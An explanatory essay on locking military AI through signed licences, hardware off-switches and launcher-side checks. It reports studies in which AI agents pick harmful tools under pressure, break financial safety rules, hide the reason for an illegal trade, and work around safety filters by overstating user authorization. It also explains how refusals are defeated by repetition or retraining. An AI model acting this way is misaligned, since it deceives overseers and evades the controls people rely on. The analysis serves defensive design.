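*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two software tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warned the model not to use the harmful tool. The safe tool returned an error every time the model tried it, while messages put the model under one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of money or resources, or a threat to its own survival. The 5,874 tasks covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and models that copy themselves without permission. Nothing in the simulation could cause real harm.

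The models chose the harmful tool more often as the pressure rose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate under pressure, at 79 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest among the leading models the team compared. The tool's name also mattered. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8 per cent of the time when it had an alarming name, such as one that mentioned forcing an escalation of privileges. When the team gave the same tools harmless names but kept the descriptions and warnings, the rate rose to 59.3 per cent. This matters for military software, which often uses bland names for violent acts.

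Newer models do not all follow this pattern. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) gives the share of simulated financial tasks in which eight models broke safety rules under three conditions:

| Model | Nobody asks for a violation | The user asks for one | Another character applies pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
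| Qwen3-Max | 17.3% | 32.6% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| o3-mini | 18.0% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |

Pressure from another character clearly raised the rate for five models, barely changed it for GPT-5.4-mini, and slightly lowered it for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Better training may therefore make a model less sensitive to pressure. But even the two best models broke the rules about one time in ten while pursuing the task, even though nobody had asked them to.

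Models' explanations for breaking rules can sound very human. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes models that, when short of time and resources, justified safety violations as necessary compromises to help the user. Models gave such justifications openly in the purchasing tasks of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), which at least leaves a record for a reviewer. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 worked as a simulated stock trader, made an illegal trade under pressure from its manager and then hid the reason.

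A model's refusals have two weaknesses that human rules have to a lesser degree. First, a user can keep repeating a request. If a model refuses a request 80 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have about an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one answer. A coded lock on a bomb can shut down after a few wrong codes, but counting a model's refusals requires separate software. Second, copies of a model have the same flaws, so a message that gets past one will often get past another. Two copies checking each other are therefore a poor substitute for the two-person rule.

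These experiments don't show how often a military model would break a rule in a crisis. Sehwag and colleagues made the safe tool fail, so the model could finish the task only by doing harm, whereas an officer can often wait or ask for help. The harmful choices in their test were also plainly wrong. In war, a launch that would be lawful with a valid order may be a disaster without one, and testing whether models avoid harmful tools doesn't measure how well they can tell a valid order from a false one. Armed forces may also use versions of a model with different training, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. The experiments do show that a developer cannot treat a model's refusal in calm conditions as evidence that it will refuse under stress.

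### Why a model is harder to lock than a warhead

The best locks on nuclear weapons are built deep among the weapon's working parts, where they block a step that every detonation requires. Nobody has found an equivalent place inside a model. Its weights are numbers in memory, and no part of them has to receive a signal before the rest can function. A developer can train the model to require a password, but this is a trained behaviour that an owner can try to train away.

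Models are also harder to lock because they can be copied. A thief who triggers a bomb's defences loses the bomb, and even a hostile government would have a limited number of stolen bombs to lose. Some defences for models imitate this by making harmful retraining wreck the model's general ability. But an attacker whose model collapses has lost only some computing time, and can load a fresh copy and try a different method. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials per attack, which would have been impractical with warheads. The attacker can also leave the approved original in place for inspectors to find while using the altered copy elsewhere.

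Finally, an owner who can't unlock a model can replace it. A battery commander with a locked nuclear shell has no other to use, but a headquarters whose model refuses a task may be able to download another within hours. The substitute may be less capable, and connecting it to the unit's systems takes time.

Models cannot run without processors, a dependency that resembles a warhead's. A chip that required a licence to operate would therefore act as a lock. But ordinary processors, which need no licence, are widely available, and smaller models already run on them.

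### Locking what the model is connected to

The firmest lock therefore seems to be outside the model, on whatever the model needs to do harm. If a missile launcher accepts only commands that carry an officer's code, a launch still requires that code even if someone has retrained the model, deleted its instructions or replaced it with another. The lock is on a physical machine that nobody can copy and that every launch must go through. In Sehwag and colleagues' scenarios, a model without access to the harmful tool could not have chosen it, however much pressure it was under.

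The Patriot battery that shot down the American F/A-18 in 2003 had a barrier of this kind while its launchers were on standby. An officer took them off standby without realizing that the computer would fire. An outside lock can therefore contain a faulty computer, but the person who opens it must still know what the computer will do next.

The conclusion is weaker for systems that only give advice. A model that recommends targets does not need to be connected to a weapon, because an officer reads the list and gives the order. A code on the launcher would confirm that the officer approved the strike, but not that he had examined the evidence. If he has 20 seconds for each target and the model is usually right, he may approve nearly everything. The useful controls would limit how many targets he may approve in an hour, or require a second person to check the evidence separately. Both are procedural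 rules, although software could enforce the first.

Surveillance is even harder to prevent with a lock, because the harmful act is the analysis, which can take place entirely within the agency's own computers. The lock would have to be on the records, for example by keeping them encrypted until a judge approved a search. That could work for a database the agency consults occasionally, but it would do little about records the agency had already copied to the machine where the model runs.

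An outside lock also has to cover every route to the launcher. A model with no account on the launcher's network might still have email, a programming tool or a careless administrator's password, and a capable model pursuing a task may find a path the designers overlooked. Having the launcher check every command for a code is therefore safer than just leaving the model off the network's list of users.

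Wherever the lock is, people at the air-defence headquarters may be able to open it. An administrator there could give the model an account on the launcher's network in a few minutes, and a commander expecting an attack might order him to. If the officer's code is in a drawer in the same room, a frightened crew can enter it for every track the model reports. To restrain the headquarters as well as the model, the government would have to keep the permission out of the headquarters' reach.

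## Unlocking AI capabilities with a key held outside the unit

The closest AI counterpart to a PAL, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, is a lock that keeps a capability off until the machine receives a signed licence. The licence is a small file that lists what the machine may do, and the machine checks its signature before switching the capability on. If the signing key is at a distant headquarters, the crew cannot issue a licence themselves.

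A licence can also be narrower than a code, since it can be limited to one machine, one task and a set period, while a code works for anyone who learns it until somebody changes it. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots that no standards body has adopted, argues that a robot's proven ability to do a job does not give it permission to do it. Under the proposal, someone would have to authorize each robot for a specific task at a specific site.

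### Chips that stop without a licence

Most detailed proposals put the lock in the processors that run AI models. Their designers were mainly worried about smuggled chips and dangerous training projects, not weapons. The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips, and Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, looked for the simplest way to make a smuggled chip useless. He proposed that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, stop it from working without a current licence. This is called offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent network connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the chip counts its own computations and shuts down or slows sharply once it has used up its allowance.

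A skilled attacker might defeat firmware by finding one weak point. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposed building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block would control some simple but necessary operation, such as routing data left or right, and would work like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the operation it controls is off.
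2. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block switches off again.

As in attestation, the random number stops anyone reusing an old message. The chip holds only the public key, so a thief could not learn the secret key by taking the chip apart. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the transistors on a chip with 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Warhead designers similarly buried the lock among the parts that make the weapon work.

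The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a generator failure could leave a military unit without its computer until a new licence arrived. The allowance also counts operations rather than hours, so a chip that sat idle through a crisis would still have its permission afterwards. A military version would need a protected clock and memory that survives a power cut, and an attacker could tamper with both.

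The scale is different too. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret, well-funded project from using 10,000 or more chips. His design would succeed if a laboratory needed a month to unlock each chip, but a drone may need only one.

### Flexible guarantees and the swapped chip

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious device called FlexHEG. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could also destroy the chip.

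The second processor could enforce rules set by its owner, a government or a group of governments. It might require a licence for some tasks or for any use, and several states might have to sign it. An owner could also commit to a rule that even the owner could not remove for a fixed period. When a licence ran out, the device could fall back to a "baseline ruleset" of permitted uses instead of shutting down completely.

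A processor can inspect a computation without being able to tell what it is for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion paper, acknowledges that a chip would struggle to detect that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. A chip licence could therefore restrict a military computer to an approved model, but controlling firing would still require a separate check on the launcher.

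Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG chips in drones might let states prove to each other what limits they had programmed in. They also warn that making sure nobody can swap out the chip in a conflict is "a very difficult problem". The companion paper adds that a rival would need to check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

A crew probably could not bypass the chip by replacing it if the launcher accepted only commands signed by the original. But a government that owns the launcher could change both the chip and the launcher, and could store unrestricted chips for a war. Licensed chips are therefore more promising for helping a government control its own units than for helping rival governments control each other.

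Some of the necessary parts exist. Commercial processors already offer confidential computing, which combines hardware encryption with attestation. Researchers have used it to prototype tests that keep the model secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer. Engineers have also built small circuits that generate random numbers and check signatures.

The complete locks have been designed but not built. Petrie and colleagues expect FlexHEG to need several years of development, and they call its use in military systems more speculative. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where hardware and AI specialists left protection against well-resourced physical attackers as an open research problem. Chip makers would also have to agree to build the locks in, probably because a law or treaty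 required it.

### Arkin's two-person override

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to give armed robots software that blocked any shot forbidden by the laws of war or by the robots' orders. But a commander might insist on firing anyway, so Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) designed an override in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*.

Before the robot could take a shot that would break its rules, two people had to send separate coded authorizations, neither from the platform that launched the robot. The operator also had to read and tick off each rule the shot would break. The system would then notify military lawyers and international authorities. But a single operator at the console could immediately stop the robot from firing.

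The logic, at least as described, has a flaw. A single override signal reverses whatever the software decides. Suppose the software permits a shot and the operator uses the override to stop it. If the software then changes its setting to "do not fire" while the override is still on, the override reverses that too, and the robot can fire. The two-person requirement might prevent this, but only if the system rechecked it every time the setting changed. Separate "stop" and "permit" signals, with "stop" always taking priority, would be safer.

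Arkin and colleagues' choice of the operator and his immediate superior is also questionable, because the two would probably share the same information and be under the same pressure. Arkin and colleagues did not generally recommend overriding the robot, and thought it might be wiser to leave out the override feature.

They built and tested a system that briefed operators on their obligations before a mission, but they did not test the override. The Army funded the project with $300,000 over three years. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the results.

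### One model with different safeguards

By 2026, AI companies were already unlocking capabilities for selected customers. On 1 September, Anthropic released one model in two forms, which have identical weights according to its *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards against dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organizations. At release, it did so for the life sciences, with cybersecurity to follow "in the near future".

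In August, OpenAI similarly offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code but will not create exploits. The small group of testers with full access includes the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026).

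These releases show that a supplier can withhold a capability from most customers without building a second model. They differ from a PAL in that the supplier decides who gets access and can enforce that decision only while it controls the computers or the filters. Anthropic controlled neither with Claude Gov. Approval also depends mainly on who the customer is, so a vetted organization doesn't need new permission when a crisis begins.

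Anthropic's tests suggest that a model should not check its own permissions. The company's Mythos 5.1 model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 model did. In fewer than 100 per million monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. A separate program can check for a valid signature instead, and persuasion does not affect the result.

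### A targeting assistant with three levels

Suppose an air-defence battery guards a port, and its computer runs a targeting assistant with three levels:

- *Level 1, analysis:* it sorts radar tracks and describes what they might be.
- *Level 2, recommendation:* it also ranks targets, and an officer decides whether to fire.
- *Level 3, automatic engagement:* it can also launch interceptors at incoming missiles, and at nothing else, without waiting for an officer.

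A licence specifies the level, the device, the model version, the area and the expiry time. For level 3, the launcher itself checks the licence. The crew can always launch an interceptor by hand under their normal rules, and any crew member can switch off the automatic mode.

| Stage | Licence | The crew can | The crew cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Level 1 for 30 days | Use the analysis and launch by hand | Get recommendations or automatic launches |
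| Alert, Monday 06:00 | Level 3 for 48 hours | Use all three levels at this port | Use automatic launches against aircraft or ground targets, outside the area, or from another launcher |
| Lost link, Tuesday 06:00 | Same licence, 24 hours left | Carry on as before | Extend the licence or run a new model version |
| Expiry, Wednesday 06:00 | Back to level 1 | Use the analysis, launch by hand and send for a new licence | Get recommendations or automatic launches |

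During the alert, limiting the licence to "incoming missiles only" protects aircraft only if the battery can tell them from missiles. The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had classified it as a missile, so a licence like this would have allowed the launch. The licence should also set narrow limits on the speed, height and course of anything the launcher may engage automatically.

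Level 2 is harder to lock, because the crew could run another model on a laptop and ask it to rank the targets.

When the link fails on Tuesday, the crew can keep using level 3 without headquarters, but headquarters can no longer withdraw it. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire at noon, the battery could remain in automatic mode for another 18 hours. Petrie and colleagues argue that letting a licence expire is the only reliable way to switch off a device remotely, because the device's owner can block any stop command. A short licence therefore limits the damage from a wrong decision but gives the crew less time to restore the link.

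They could renew the licence by courier, which Petrie suggests as a fallback for his chips. If headquarters is six hours away by road, the round trip takes 12 of the 24 hours left, so the officials with the keys have 12 hours to decide. The crew might also need a new licence before then, because the old one no longer applies if the battery has to move out of the area to avoid an attack, or if engineers find a fault and send a corrected model.

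If the link fails while a level 3 licence is in force, the licence could run for another 12 hours, once. This would be safer than having level 3 switch on by itself whenever the link fails, which would let the crew unlock it by unplugging the antenna. With the extension, the crew could still gain 12 hours by cutting the link, but they could not unlock anything that headquarters had not already approved.

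At expiry, interceptors already in flight would continue, and the assistant would return to level 1. If missiles arrived five minutes later, the crew would have to fire by hand and might miss some that the automatic mode would have stopped.

### How many people should have to sign

The government could require signatures from more than one person. Suppose there are three keyholders, and each can be reached 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each would wrongly approve 10 per cent of improper requests. If the three act independently and any two signatures are enough, the chance of reaching at least two of them is:

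0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The chance that at least two approve an improper request is 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 0.028. Other rules give different results:

| Signatures needed | Enough holders reachable | Improper request approved |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 90% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |
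| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% |

Requiring two of three key holders is safer and more reliable than relying on one, and requiring three of five is better still. A government could apparently make the system as safe and reliable as it liked by adding more holders.

But the holders are unlikely to act independently in a crisis, just as the Fletcher Committee did not expect missile officers to. One attack on a communications centre could cut off all three. They may read the same false warning, or the same general may tell them that the port will be lost without automatic fire. The second person to sign may also assume that the first checked the facts.

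If half of each holder's 10 per cent chance of being unreachable comes from failures that cut off all three together, the chance of reaching at least two of them falls from 97.2 to 94.2 per cent. If half of their wrong approvals come from false reports that convince all three, the risk of improper release rises from 2.8 to 5.8 per cent. If all failures of both kinds are shared, the chance of reaching two holders is 90 per cent and the risk of improper release is 10 per cent, the same as with a single holder.

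The keyholders should therefore work in different places, use different communications links and report to different superiors. At least one should be able to check the warning without relying on the unit that wants the licence. Keeping the keyholders independent would take time and money, and a government might be tempted to save both by putting them all in one command centre.

### Who should hold the keys

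| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher command | Knows the military situation and has staff on duty at all hours | Wants the capability itself |
| Separate agency | Is not responsible for winning the battle | May defer to commanders about what is urgent |
| Legislature | Has democratic authority | Is too slow to approve individual operations |
| Supplier | Knows how the model fails | Has no public mandate and may have commercial interests |
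| Ally | Is outside the national chain of command | Could block the country's own defence |

Higher command is the obvious choice to hold the key if speed matters most. It can also tell a battery's local panic from a wider attack, but Malmstrom showed the risk of making a headquarters responsible for a safeguard it wants relaxed. Requiring a second signature from an agency outside that command would help. The agency would need its own duty officers and independent access to warning information, or it would soon approve whatever the commanders sent it.

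A legislature cannot easily debate a 48-hour licence during an attack, but it could decide in peacetime which levels may ever be licensed, for how long and against what kinds of target. The launcher could then reject any licence outside those limits. Hardware limits might also help to keep a largely AI-based military under civilian control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that whoever controlled the AI in such a military would in practice control the country.

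The supplier could have a narrower role. Its engineers could sign a statement that a particular model version had passed its tests, and government officials could sign off on the level, area and expiry. The supplier would contribute what it knows about the model well before a crisis but would have no say over whether a battery could use the model on a particular night.

An ally's veto makes most sense when the ally owns or supplies the weapon, as the United States did with the bombs on NATO aircraft. A government is unlikely to accept a veto over the air defences of its own capital, because the ally might see the threat differently or be trying to stay out of the war.

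### Seconds, stolen keys and rivals

One objection is that missile defence leaves no time to ask for permission. This is a serious problem if someone has to approve each launch, as with the telephone call that Pentagon officials say Anthropic suggested. In the port example, headquarters issues the licence hours earlier, so the launcher only has to check a file it already has. The drawback is that once the automatic mode is on, nobody outside the battery reviews each shot.

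A licence issued during an alert does not help against an attack that comes without warning. The government might therefore keep automatic fire licensed all the time for a system that can only defend itself at short range. The US military has long accepted some automation of this kind. Arkin and colleagues list the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, among the weapons that already used lethal force autonomously to some degree. A permanent licence still limits what the weapon may engage, and from where, but it removes the separate decision to allow automatic fire in a crisis.

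A second objection is that an enemy would attack the licensing system. It could destroy the keys so that batteries couldn't get new licences, steal the keys to sign its own licences, or cut the communication links to the batteries. Petrie suggests keeping backup keys in several places, requiring several signatures, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days. Some of these remedies work against each other. Every backup is another key that could be stolen, and a longer licence helps a battery that has been cut off but also helps anyone who obtained one wrongly.

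His design also makes a stolen key hard to replace, because the manufacturer builds the matching public key into the chip's circuits. If thieves stole enough keys to sign valid licences, the owner would have to replace the affected chips or stop them from running some other way. A military system would need a secure way to change the keys its devices accept, and attackers could target that too.

Officials could keep the keys on a computer with no network connection, sign licences there and send out only the finished files. The keys would then be much harder for hackers, or a model with Astra's abilities, to reach. Issuing licences this way would be slower, but the alert at the port gave the officials some warning.

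The last objection is that a rival may not restrict its own AI. This matters less when the licence is meant to stop a government's own crews from acting without authority. The United States wanted locks on its nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union had them, because an unauthorized American launch would have been a disaster. The objection matters more if the licence makes a force much slower, because commanders will then press for licences that last a long time, or for none at all.

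An agreement between rivals would be harder to keep. If the chips could only report what a drone was programmed to do, either side could stop reporting at any time. The companion FlexHEG paper suggests that such an arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. It also discusses letting blocs of states disable much of each other's AI computing. That might give weaker states some leverage over civilian data centres, but no sensible government would let an enemy switch off its air defences.

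A simple model by Petrie and colleagues suggests that states would keep an agreement on AI development if breaking it gave a state at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, an uncoordinated race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A short calculation gives a similar result. If the existing balance counts as 1, and defeat or catastrophe as 0, a state that breaks the agreement at those limits can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as it would have had by keeping it.

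The model depends on the other side detecting a breach quickly. That may be realistic for a large data centre, which takes months to build and uses a lot of electricity. But a government could replace the chips in its drones inside an ordinary maintenance hangar, and its rival might not find out until the drones were in use.
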